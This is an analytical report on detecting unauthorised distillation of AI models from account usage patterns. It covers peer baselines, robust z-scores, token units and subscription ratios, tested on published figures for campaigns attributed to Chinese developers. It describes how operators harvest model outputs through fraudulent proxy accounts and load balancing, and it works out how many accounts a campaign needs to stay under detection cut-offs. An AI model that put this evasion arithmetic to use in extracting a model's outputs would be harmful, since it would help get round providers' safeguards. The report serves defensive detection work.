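# Detecting industrial-scale distillation from account usage patterns

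## What providers are looking for, and what they can see

Distillation is a way of training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many prompts to a strong model, the "teacher", stores the answers, and adjusts a weaker model, the "student", until it gives similar answers to similar prompts. The student acquires part of the teacher's ability for far less than the teacher cost to build. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and the practice is legitimate whenever the owner of the outputs permits it. A distillation campaign is an organised, unauthorised effort to collect a model's outputs for training, usually through many accounts. The American model providers OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese competitors of running such campaigns.

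A single request seldom shows whether the sender is distilling a model. A programmer who asks for a worked solution to a coding problem sends the same text whether she wants to read the answer or train a model on it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) includes a sample prompt like those the company saw in campaigns to distill its Claude models. The prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with real data and complete reasoning, which any business customer might request. According to Anthropic, the pattern becomes clear only when variations of such a prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow capability. Providers therefore start with records of how accounts behave over time.

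### Why a campaign needs many exchanges and many accounts

An exchange is one request to a model together with its response. Each exchange provides at most one training example, and a student model needs a great many varied examples before it handles new cases well. Anthropic said that some of the traffic it found was used to collect high-quality answers for direct training, and some to generate tens of thousands of distinct tasks for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well.

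In reinforcement learning, the teacher can also grade the student's answers. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had Claude grade answers against a rubric so that the scores could guide another model's training. Grading can require many requests. If a developer has 20,000 tasks and the student attempts each one 16 times, a single pass produces 320,000 answers to grade. Agentic work, in which a model carries out a job step by step with software tools, also requires many requests because each step is usually a separate one. If a recorded job takes 50 steps, 20,000 jobs produce a million exchanges.

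These figures are only illustrations, but they suggest that distillation may take millions of exchanges for some purposes and far fewer for others. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, whose campaign concentrated on agentic coding and tool use, and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek, which sought reasoning and grading data. A provider that watched only for volume would have been much more likely to notice MiniMax than DeepSeek.

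Operators have several reasons to divide such a workload among accounts. Providers cap how much one account can use in a given period, so collecting a lot of data takes either a long time or more accounts. An operator with a single account also loses all access if the provider closes it. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic saw synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods across accounts. It interpreted this as "load balancing", in which software divides work among accounts to increase throughput, improve reliability and avoid detection. Anthropic also does not sell commercial access to Claude in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so a developer there cannot open one large corporate account in its own name.

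### The routes of access

The most direct route is a metered account for an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model automatically. The customer pays by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. High volume is normal on these accounts because businesses build products on the API. A flat-rate subscription instead charges a fixed monthly fee for using a chat application or coding tool up to a limit. Providers price most of these plans for one person, but several people or programs can share a login, and American agencies allege that Chinese developers have bought premium subscriptions in bulk for that purpose.

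Customers can also reach a model through another company. Large cloud platforms offer outside developers' models, and the customer's contract and bill are then with the cloud company. An aggregator gives its customers access to many developers' models through one account. It forwards their requests under its own credentials, so a model developer may see thousands of small customers as one very large one.

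A proxy reseller sells access through accounts that it controls and hides the real user from the provider. American agencies call the Chinese grey market in such services "transfer stations". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that these services charge a fraction of the official price. Anthropic calls the network of fraudulent accounts behind them a "hydra cluster". The accounts are spread over Anthropic's own API and third-party clouds, and a new one replaces each account Anthropic bans. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

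The table shows what a model's developer can usually see on each route. Contracts and privacy settings vary, most of all on cloud platforms.

| Route | What the developer usually sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Metered API account | Registration details, account age, payment method, network address; time, size and text of each request | The person behind a false registration |
| Flat-rate subscription | The same, and how close the account comes to its usage limit | How many people or programs share the login |
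| Cloud platform | Total volume; account details, timing and text only so far as the contract allows | The customer's identity and payment details, which the cloud company holds |
| Aggregator | One large account in the aggregator's name, with the time and text of its requests | Which of the aggregator's customers sent which request |
| Proxy reseller | Many accounts that look like separate customers, each with its own age, payment method and traffic | The real users, and the single operator behind the accounts |

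The developer cannot see what happens to an answer after delivery on any of these routes. On the last two, an account also no longer corresponds to a single customer. An aggregator gathers many users into one account, and a proxy reseller can spread one user's requests over thousands of accounts that each serve other people too. Per-account statistics then reflect how the intermediary distributes requests as much as how anyone uses the model.

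An intermediary cannot, however, remove the task from the prompt, because the model needs it to answer. Campaign operators strip identifying information from their requests, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), but the task's wording and arrival time remain. Some company in the chain therefore always has both, though it may not be the company looking for the campaign.

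### Baselines, and three questions to keep apart

A behavioural baseline is a statistical description of normal use against which a provider compares an account. To build one, an analyst chooses a quantity, such as exchanges per day, and a peer group, meaning the accounts that make a fair comparison: for example, those on the same plan and of the same age. The analyst then records how the quantity varies within the group over some period. An account's position follows from a simple proportion. If the account has the value *x*, then

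*p*(*x*) = (number of peers with a value of *x* or more) ÷ (number of peers).

Suppose 12 of 10,000 comparable subscriptions send 900 or more requests on a given day. An account that sends 900 then has a *p* of 0.0012. This value measures how rare such high usage is among the account's peers, but not what caused it.

The result depends heavily on the choice of peers, and normal use changes over time. *AI agents use five times more tokens than humans, OpenRouter data shows* (Rijo, 2026) reports data from the aggregator OpenRouter in which AI agents consumed nearly five times as many tokens as human users. A baseline drawn from people typing questions would flag an honest customer who leaves a coding agent running overnight. Also, if a campaign's accounts are already in the peer group when the analyst measures it, their behaviour becomes part of what counts as normal. A campaign with thousands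 of accounts on one plan could shift the upper end of the distribution considerably.

Providers supplement baselines with tools that search for known signs of distillation. Anthropic says it has built classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" systems that look for patterns typical of distillation, including attempts to elicit chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model produces before answering. Comparing usage with a baseline can also reveal previously unseen methods, but it flags harmless new behavior too.

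A provider needs different evidence to determine whether an account's use is abnormal, whether it is distillation, and who is behind it. The provider can establish that use is abnormal by comparing usage counts with those of a suitable peer group. It cannot confirm distillation from these counts because the training takes place later, on machines it does not control, so it has to infer the purpose from the content and arrangement of the requests. Anthropic pointed to heavy volume in a few subject areas, very repetitive structures, and content that matched what is most useful for training.

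A business that processes documents around the clock may be highly abnormal and have no interest in training a model, while an account that carries a small share of a large distillation campaign may look entirely ordinary. Some use also breaks the rules without being distillation. The American agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for internal software development as well as for collecting training data. Many customers of a proxy reseller may just want a model they cannot buy in their own country. A provider that uncovers a proxy network has found unauthorised access, but still has to show that some of the traffic was used to train a rival's model.

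Identifying who is behind the accounts takes different evidence. Anthropic said that it attributed each campaign with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases from industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It used metadata to trace activity to specific researchers at DeepSeek and to match the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. None of this evidence depends on the volume of use, and an account can send a very large number of requests without leaving any of it.

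### The advisory of 8 September 2026

The fullest official statement on the subject is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory issued on 8 September 2026 by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. In it, the agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, from models including versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

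They recommend that American AI companies detect anomalous prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. They also recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers, which makes those responses less valuable as training data, and sharing intelligence so that model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators can connect activity that each sees only in part.

Under detection, the agencies tell providers to monitor three usage signals:

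- subscription-to-usage ratios, which compare what a customer pays for with what the customer consumes;
- immediate maximum usage from new accounts, where a newcomer exhausts its allowance at once and does not build up to it;
- enterprise-scale throughput, which is most telling when it comes from an individual's subscription.

Providers have to decide for themselves how to define each signal. Usage could mean requests, tokens or the equivalent cost at API prices. An account might count as new for a day or for a month, and enterprises vary widely in size. The advisory's executive summary gives no formula or threshold for any of the three signals, and neither Help Net Security nor SecureWorld reports one in its account of the later sections. SecureWorld does relay a remark that campaigns sent from thousands to millions of queries on a single topic, "far exceeding legitimate use", but that range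 is too wide to serve as a cut-off.

The first signal has no settled name. Help Net Security lists "anomalous subscription-to-API usage ratios" among the advisory's indicators, a phrase that could refer to the balance between a customer's subscription traffic and its API traffic rather than to the value received per dollar of fee. It also lists continuous use without idle periods, coordinated behaviour across pools of accounts, and sudden changes in identifying metadata.

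The three signals work better on some access routes than on others. On a subscription, the gap between the fixed fee and actual consumption is informative. On a metered API, the bill rises with use, so the same comparison is almost useless. Enterprise-scale throughput is normal for an aggregator, so it doesn't stand out there. The proxy networks that Anthropic described in February spread their traffic over its API and third-party clouds, where two of the three signals are weakest.

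The advisory's lists of targeted models also call for some caution. They include Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. However, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, and the agencies note that R1 came out early that year. Later revisions of R1 and V3 might account for part of the mismatch. The list for Moonshot AI includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away for people to run on their own computers, so collecting its outputs requires no OpenAI account. These problems do not refute the main accusation, but they suggest that the lists are too imprecise to use for reconstructing a campaign's timing.

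### The disclosures and the evidence behind them

ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation as early as January 2025. The 2026 disclosures began in earnest on 23 February, when Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax and reported over 16 million exchanges through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memo alleging campaigns that used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The State Department sent a cable asking diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, and TechRadar covered the cable before a US–China summit planned for May. At roughly the same time, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six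 Chinese AI firms* (2026), Anthropic accused Alibaba of having run the largest campaign against Claude. In June Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of distilling Claude Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The advisory followed in September, and China's commerce ministry denied the allegations.

Nearly all of the evidence in this sequence comes from the providers that consider themselves injured or from agencies of their government. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it published only totals, descriptions and one approximated prompt, not the underlying logs. It has understandable reasons for withholding the logs, which contain customers' text and would show campaign operators how the company found them. Without them, outsiders can check whether the claims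 are consistent and plausible, but not whether they are true.

The later statements do not always add independent confirmation either. The advisory's account of MiniMax redirecting its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which SecureWorld describes, matches what Anthropic had reported in February, and the agencies cite industry disclosures on the size of proxy networks. SecureWorld also notes that the agencies infer the Chinese government's likely awareness, without direct evidence of state direction. Anthropic used its findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. That interest is a reason to want an outside check on its figures, though it does not make them wrong.

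Litigation might have provided one, because each side in a lawsuit can demand the other's records. An intellectual-property compliance specialist told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies had preferred lobbying to civil suits because neither American nor Chinese law gives them a clear way to bring a claim. Information about ordinary customers is just as scarce. Anthropic's February post doesn't include the number of exchanges a typical subscriber or API customer sends in a day, so outsiders need a baseline from other sources to judge how unusual the campaign accounts were.

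## Counting exchanges per account per day

Exchanges per account per day is the simplest measure of volume, and Anthropic has published enough figures to test it on several campaigns. It is also the natural way to look for enterprise-scale throughput, one of the three usage signals in the agencies' advisory. A provider needs a baseline to judge whether an account's volume is too high, and an average is a poor one.

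### Building a baseline from an account's peers

Suppose an analyst defines the peer group as all accounts on one subscription plan that are between one and three months old. For each account, she counts the exchanges on a typical active day. She excludes idle days because they would pull the baseline towards zero and because the method below uses logarithms, which are undefined at zero.

The counts will be heavily skewed, because most customers use a model lightly and a few use it enormously. Suppose seven accounts send 5, 8, 12, 20, 33, 50 and 3,000 exchanges a day. Their mean is 447, which is far from every account's count. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is about 1,042, so the account with 3,000 is only 2.45 standard deviations above the mean. No account in a group of seven can exceed 2.45, because an extreme value increases the standard deviation along with its own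 distance from the mean.

Two changes fix this. The analyst first replaces each count *x* with its natural logarithm, ln *x*, so that equal ratios become equal distances: the step from 10 exchanges to 20 is then as large as the step from 100 to 200. She also replaces the mean with the median, the middle value, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD). To find the MAD, she takes each account's distance from the median, ignoring the sign, and picks the middle one of those distances. An account's score is

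*z* = (ln *x* − median of ln *x*) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant 1.4826 expresses the score in standard deviations. It equals 1 ÷ 0.6745, because half of all values in a normal distribution lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre.

Among the seven accounts, the median of the logs is ln 20, the MAD is 0.92, and the heaviest user scores 3.7. If that account sent 30,000 exchanges, its score would rise to 5.4, but the median and the MAD would not change. Unlike the proportion *p*(*x*), which only ranks an account among its peers, *z* also measures how far ahead of them the account is.

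### How undetected campaign accounts distort the baseline

The median and the MAD are little affected by a few extreme accounts, but a large block of them can shift both. In an invented peer group, honest accounts have a median of 20 exchanges a day, and the logs of their daily counts are normally distributed with a MAD of 0.9. An account in this group scores 3 at about 1,095 exchanges a day. If a campaign's accounts make up a tenth of the group and each send 857 exchanges a day, the median rises to 24 and the MAD to 1.03, so an account has to send about 2,360 exchanges a day to score 3. The campaign accounts' own score falls from 2.8 to 2.3, or to 1.2 if they make up three-tenths of the group.

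The size of the effect depends on how broadly the analyst defines the peer group. In a group of 3.5 million, 3,500 campaign accounts are one in a thousand and have almost no effect. Among the accounts opened in one country in one week, the same 3,500 could be a substantial share. Narrower peer groups allow fairer comparisons, but a campaign can distort them more easily.

Removing the flagged accounts and recalculating helps only if the first pass flags part of the campaign, and in this example a cut-off of 3 would flag none of it. The provider could instead compute the baseline from accounts it has reason to trust, such as those of customers who have proved their identity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes systems that can require such proof when they detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. Customers checked for those reasons are an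 unrepresentative sample because something about them had already looked suspicious, so a random sample of verified accounts would be a better baseline.

### Comparing an account with its own past

The same formula works with an account's own earlier daily counts instead of its peers' counts. Suppose a small company has sent around 10 exchanges a day for months, the logarithms of its daily counts have a MAD of 0.4, and one day it sends 282. That day scores 5.6 against the company's own history and 2.0 against the invented peer group.

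This comparison suits stolen credentials, because the account has a genuine history and the thief's traffic departs from it. Anthropic reports that proxy services often use API keys stolen from legitimate companies and individuals. The method could also have helped with Alibaba, which ran its campaign through two main pools of accounts and quickly moved its traffic to the second when Anthropic banned the first. Any accounts in the second pool that were already in use would have shown a jump in volume, even if the new volume was ordinary for their plan.

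If a campaign runs a new account at full rate from the first day, there is no earlier behaviour to compare against. Honest customers' usage can also change abruptly. A developer who installs a coding agent may send twenty times as many requests the next day. A program that sends exactly 100 requests every day has a MAD of zero, so the formula would divide by zero unless the analyst set a minimum spread.

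It makes sense for a provider to compute both scores. A high score against the account's own past and a low one against its peers suggests a customer who has started using the model more heavily, or a stolen key that is being used carefully. The reverse suggests an account that has always been unusual.

### The published campaigns

Anthropic's September report covers distillation since February by seven Chinese developers, including Zhipu, which the American agencies call Z.AI, and the electronics maker Xiaomi. It gives totals and dates for most of them and the number of accounts for some. Earlier figures for Alibaba come from Anthropic's 10 June letter to two US senators. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim of more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

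The last column of the table divides the number of exchanges by the number of accounts and the number of days. This calculation does not come from Anthropic.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February disclosure | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | No dates given | No daily rate; about 667 per account in all |
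| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 20 days in March and April | About 13 |
| Alibaba, June letter | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 45 days, 22 April to 5 June | About 26 |
| Alibaba, September report, peak | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | One day | About 857 |
| Alibaba, September report, total | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first pool; no total | 92 days, May to July | No rate |
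| Zhipu, traffic through its "cleaner" | 770,609 | 273 | Ten days in June | About 282 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Ten days | About 5.6 |
| Moonshot, total | Over 23 million | No total | 92 days, May to July | No rate |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | No figure | 14 days in July | No rate |

The February average of 667 exchanges per account is hard to interpret. It would be 22 a day over one month, but fewer than four a day over six months. It also combines very different accounts. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot, which used "hundreds" of accounts. If that means 200 to 1,000, Moonshot's average was between 3,400 and 17,000 exchanges per account.

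The daily rates assume that every account was active every day, which is unlikely. Zhipu rotated through its 273 accounts while it collected Claude's reasoning and sent it back through Claude to clean it up for training. If each account had worked for only one of the ten days, it would have sent about 2,820 exchanges that day instead of 282. Anthropic also attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days, most of them for cleaning distilled outputs. Anthropic does not say whether the same 273 accounts sent all of these. If they did, each account averaged about 1,100 a day. Alibaba's 857 is somewhat too high because it comes from dividing "nearly" 3 million exchanges by "more than" 3,500 accounts, and it describes only the campaign's busiest day.

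Anthropic's two totals for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Both periods include the 36 days from 1 May to 5 June, and the campaigns had similar targets. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026) lists agentic reasoning, software engineering and long-horizon tasks from the June letter, and the September report has much the same list. If both totals count the same kind of traffic, at most 28.8 million exchanges fell within the shared 36 days, and over 122 million must have come in the remaining 56 days of the September report's period. That is about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the letter's period.

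The campaign may have more than tripled after Anthropic wrote to the senators. Alternatively, Anthropic may have found more accounts over the summer and attributed their earlier traffic to Alibaba, in which case the June total missed much of the traffic up to that point. The September report does not explain the difference between the two figures.

The account numbers are just as hard to match, because almost 25,000 accounts over 45 days could mean 25,000 lightly used accounts, or a smaller number in use at any time, with new ones replacing those that Anthropic banned. If about 3,500 were active each day, as at the later peak, each account lasted a little over six days on average and sent about 183 exchanges a day, compared with 26 if every account was active for all 45 days.

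### Scoring the campaigns against a baseline

Anthropic's disclosures don't include figures on ordinary use, so the invented baseline is used instead. With a median of 20 and a MAD of 0.9, half the accounts send between about 8 and 49 exchanges a day. Alibaba's peak rate scores 2.8, Zhipu's rate through the cleaner scores 2.0, and Moonshot's relayed requests score −1.0. A cut-off of 3, or 1,095 exchanges a day, misses all three.

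The outcome depends as much on the peer group as on the campaign. In the next table, the MAD stays at 0.9 and only the median changes. All three groups are invented.

| Peer group | Median per day | Exchanges per day at *z* = 3 | Alibaba, 857 | Zhipu, 282 | Moonshot, 5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light chat users | 5 | 274 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Mixed subscribers | 20 | 1,095 | 2.8 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
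| Developers running coding agents | 400 | 21,905 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −3.2 |

Among light chat users, a cut-off of 3 catches both Alibaba and Zhipu. Among developers with coding agents, Alibaba's busiest accounts look only slightly busier than normal. A rate of 857 exchanges a day is one every 101 seconds around the clock, which is modest for software but more than anyone could keep up by typing. Alibaba targeted agentic work and software engineering, so the content of its requests is probably closer to that of the developers. A provider that grouped accounts by what they appear to be doing would then have put the campaign in the group where its volume stood out least.

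Lowering the cut-off also flags more honest accounts. If the logarithms of the counts follow a normal curve, a cut-off of 3 flags about 13 honest accounts in 10,000, while a cut-off of 1.9, low enough to catch Zhipu among the mixed subscribers, flags about 290.

An upper cut-off would not catch Moonshot's relay, because its accounts sent fewer requests than the median. The 5,380 accounts averaged 5.6 requests a day each, or about 30,000 a day in total. Moonshot forwarded requests to Claude from people who thought they were using its own Kimi model, showed them Claude's replies and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) contrasts this method, which Anthropic also attributes to DeepSeek, with running bulk queries.

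High volume can have causes other than distillation. Anthropic describes an app studio in China that had Claude impersonate people on more than 20 dating apps, producing about 2.36 million messages in two weeks of April 2026, or roughly 169,000 a day. Zhipu's traffic averaged 200,000 exchanges a day, with 3.4 million over 17 days. In another case, a single account exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Even 20,000 messages in a week would be about 2,860 a day and would score 3.7 among the mixed subscribers. The account was a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom was drafting a grant application for virus research. Flagging it for high volume would have been justified, but classifying it as distillation would have been wrong.

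### How many accounts a daily limit requires

A volume cut-off can affect a campaign even if no account ever crosses it, because keeping each account's use low takes more accounts. Suppose an operator wants *N* exchanges in *D* days and each account can send at most *T* a day. One account then supplies *T* × *D* exchanges, so the number of accounts that must work at the same time is

*A* = *N* ÷ (*T* × *D*).

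For the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba over 92 days, the formula gives these numbers:

| Limit per account per day | Where the limit falls | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,095 | Score of 3 among the mixed subscribers | About 1,500 |
| 282 | Zhipu's rate through the cleaner | About 5,800 |
| 50 | Just above the middle half of the mixed subscribers | About 33,000 |
| 20 | The median of the mixed subscribers | About 82,000 |

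A cut-off of 1,095 exchanges per account per day would not have hindered Alibaba. Even on a day with 3 million exchanges, it would have needed only about 2,740 accounts to stay within the limit, and Anthropic counted more than 3,500. A cut-off of 50 would have been a serious obstacle, because Alibaba would have needed 33,000 accounts on an average day and 60,000 at the peak. But about a quarter of the honest customers in the invented group send more than 50 exchanges a day. The provider could hardly treat them all as suspects, and enforcing the cut-off as a hard limit would make the plan much less useful to them.

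The formula also assumes that accounts stay open for the whole campaign. If the provider closes each one after *L* days, the operator has to open *N* ÷ (*T* × *L*) accounts in total. At 50 exchanges a day and a lifetime of ten days, 151 million exchanges would take 302,000 accounts. Halving an account's lifetime doubles the total, just as halving the daily limit would, but places no new restriction on honest customers as long as the provider closes only the operator's accounts.

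The cost of extra accounts depends on how access is billed. On a flat-rate plan, each account adds another fee. At a hypothetical $20 a month, 1,500 accounts would cost about $90,000 over three months and 33,000 would cost about $2 million, though the larger sum is still only 1.3 cents per exchange. On a metered API, splitting the same usage across more accounts doesn't change the token bill, so it adds only the overhead of opening and maintaining the accounts. For Alibaba's first pool, that overhead included disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. Stolen cards and API keys shift part of the bill to their owners.

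A proxy reseller has already opened its accounts and can recover the cost from other customers, but those customers use part of each account's daily allowance. On a network of 20,000 accounts, the size Anthropic reported in February, a limit of 50 exchanges per account per day permits a million exchanges a day. If ordinary customers used 30 of the 50, the remaining 400,000 a day would supply 151 million exchanges in a little over a year, by which time newer models would probably have replaced the target model.

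An operator facing such a limit could also collect less. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, the student's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs the operator obtains and partly on the computing power available for training. Collecting less should therefore produce a weaker student, though how much weaker is unclear. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns harvested. At 50 a day over 92 days, a million exchanges need only 217 accounts, and the 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek in February need 33. Daily limits would therefore barely affect a small campaign, although they put real pressure on one of Alibaba's size.

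Some developers may not need to send the requests themselves. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company SenseTime obtained transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic also believes that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company to harvest exchanges from the service's users. These users send requests for their own purposes and at their own pace, so no one can tell from their volume what happens to the transcripts.

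### Exchanges and tokens as units

All these rates count every exchange equally, which works poorly for coding agents because each step of a task is usually a separate request. A developer who gives an agent four 50-step tasks a day records 200 exchanges and scores 1.7 among the mixed subscribers. With 22 such tasks a day, she would pass the cut-off of 3.

Counting tokens can make the problem worse. An agent normally resends the conversation so far at every step, so that the model knows what it has already done. If the first request contains *S* tokens and each step adds *g* more, a task of *n* steps uses

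*n* × *S* + *g* × *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

input tokens. With 10,000 tokens at the start, 1,000 added at each step and 50 steps, a single task uses 1.725 million. Doubling the number of steps to 100 raises the total to 5.95 million, more than three times as much. This repetition may help to explain why agents used nearly five times as many tokens as people in the OpenRouter data that Rijo reported.

Output tokens are closer to what a distiller wants, because the distiller trains on the answers. The invented accounts below show how the ranking changes with the unit.

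| Account | Exchanges per day | Input tokens per day | Output tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person using a chat application | 20 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Developer with four 50-step agent tasks | 200 | 6.9 million | 60,000 |
| Campaign account collecting long worked solutions | 200 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Campaign account having answers graded | 200 | 800,000 | 4,000 |

The developer and the two campaign accounts have the same number of exchanges. The developer stands out on input tokens, despite having done nothing wrong. The account that collects solutions stands out on output tokens, but the grading account falls below even the chat user because a grade takes only a few tokens. Missing grading accounts matters in practice because Anthropic reports that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi all used Claude to judge answers. A provider would do better to keep the three counts separate than to choose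 one. The ratios between them are also useful, since the grading account receives one output token for every 200 input tokens it sends.

The advisory gives totals in both tokens and exchanges, but they are too imprecise to give a typical number of tokens per exchange. Anthropic gives the size of the campaigns it reports only in exchanges, so an outsider cannot tell whether Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained more or less training material per exchange than MiniMax's 13 million.

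Output tokens need to be defined when a model reasons before it answers. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning, so it generates more tokens than the customer receives. The number generated is the right measure for calculating the cost of serving an account, but the number delivered is better for measuring distillation, because the operator can train only on the tokens it receives.

A provider could also group an agent's requests by the opening text they repeat and count the whole task once. The developer in the table would then have four tasks a day, and the account collecting solutions would have 200. Grouping works less well for campaigns that collect agentic work, because an account that records 50-step coding tasks for training makes as many calls as the developer's and sends inputs just as long. Alibaba's accounts might still have stood out by their output tokens, because a fixed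 prompt in each request made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer.

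## Comparing what a subscription costs with how much it is used

One way to calculate the advisory's subscription-to-usage ratio is to put a price on the tokens an account uses and compare the total with the subscription fee. On a flat-rate plan, the two amounts can differ widely.

### Why flat fees attract bulk collection

A provider sets a flat fee with average use in mind. Suppose 100 people pay $200 a month for a plan. Ninety-five of them each use tokens that would cost $100 at the metered API price, and five run at the plan's limit and each use tokens worth $3,000. Together they pay $20,000 and use $24,500 worth of tokens. If serving those tokens costs the provider half the API price, it spends $12,250 and the plan makes money. Ten more accounts that always run at the limit would bring in $2,000 in fees and add $15,000 in costs, so the plan would lose money.

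Customers who reach their usage limit pay a fifteenth of the API price. That discount appeals to anyone who needs many tokens, whether or not they want to train a model. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese AI companies cut the cost of their campaigns by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them across teams of developers. According to SecureWorld, the advisory singles out StepFun, which used pools of employee accounts for access and balanced sessions across them. Help Net Security describes central systems that route each request according to availability and remaining quota. None of these reports includes the number of subscriptions or the price the companies paid.

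Sharing a subscription saves money even when the total amount of work stays the same. Five developers who each use a fifth of their allowance can share one plan and together pay a fifth of what five separate plans would cost.

A large campaign could save millions of dollars by using subscriptions. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. If each of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba had 500 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens, they would cost about $9.4 million at those prices. The same exchanges would cost about $624,000 through fully used $200 plans that each yield $3,000 worth of tokens. The token counts are invented, and some or all of the real traffic may not have come through subscriptions.

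Resellers depend on the same discount. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* describes proxy services that sell at a tenth of the official price. If a reseller charges that price and pays its subscription fees in full, it breaks even only when each plan yields tokens worth ten times its fee. If a $200 plan yields fifteen times its fee, the reseller sells $3,000 worth of tokens for $300 and keeps $100. It could break even at a lower multiple if it paid with stolen cards or also made money from its customers' exchanges, which Tom's Hardware says such services can harvest as training data.

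### Three ratios the phrase could mean

The advisory's phrase puts the subscription first. Dividing usage by the subscription is easier to read, because heavier use then gives a higher number.

The *value ratio* compares what an account's tokens would have cost on the API with the fee:

*V* = (*I* × *p*ᵢ + *O* × *p*ₒ) ÷ *F*,

where *I* and *O* are the account's input and output tokens in a month, *p*ᵢ and *p*ₒ are their API prices, and *F* is the monthly fee. A high *V* picks out the accounts that get the most for their money, including shared logins and resellers' accounts. It misses a collector who spreads the work thinly over many subscriptions, or who needs only a small amount of data. It also measures the customer's saving and not the provider's loss, since the API price includes a margin of unknown size.

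The *allowance ratio* divides usage by the most the plan permits in the same period:

*A* = *U* ÷ *Q*.

An account with an *A* of 1 has used its full allowance. This measure identifies accounts at their limits on any plan, but it does not account for the plan's size. According to AI Toolbox, Anthropic's $200 plan, now called Ultra, provides ten times the weekly usage of the $20 Pro plan. An Ultra account at 40% of its allowance therefore has a lower *A* than a Pro account at its limit, although it uses four times as much.

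Those figures also imply that Ultra provides no more weekly usage per dollar than Pro. If the provider measures allowances at API prices, *V* is therefore *A* multiplied by the same constant on both plans, so the two measures rank accounts identically. A bulk buyer still has a reason to prefer Ultra, because the buyer needs only a tenth as many accounts for the same usage.

The *seat ratio* is for organisations:

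*S* = *U*ₒᵣ₉ ÷ *n*,

where *U*ₒᵣ₉ is the organisation's total usage and *n* is either its number of paid seats or its number of known staff. The choice of *n* decides what the ratio can find. Suppose an ordinary developer uses $150 worth of tokens a month. If 100 developers share 20 seats, usage is $750 per seat, which is high, and $150 per person, which is normal. If a ten-person company instead buys 100 seats and runs each at $150, usage per seat looks normal and usage per person is $1,500. Dividing by seats therefore detects sharing, while dividing by staff detects an organisation with more accounts than people to use them.

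Staff numbers are hard to check and may leave out contractors. The provider can also calculate the seat ratio only for accounts it has tied to an organisation. Anthropic's *法律和合規*, the Chinese edition of its legal page for Claude Code, places Team and Enterprise customers under commercial terms and Pro and Max users under consumer terms. A company that buys Max plans one by one can look like many unrelated consumers until the provider links the accounts.

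### What the value ratio comes to at current prices

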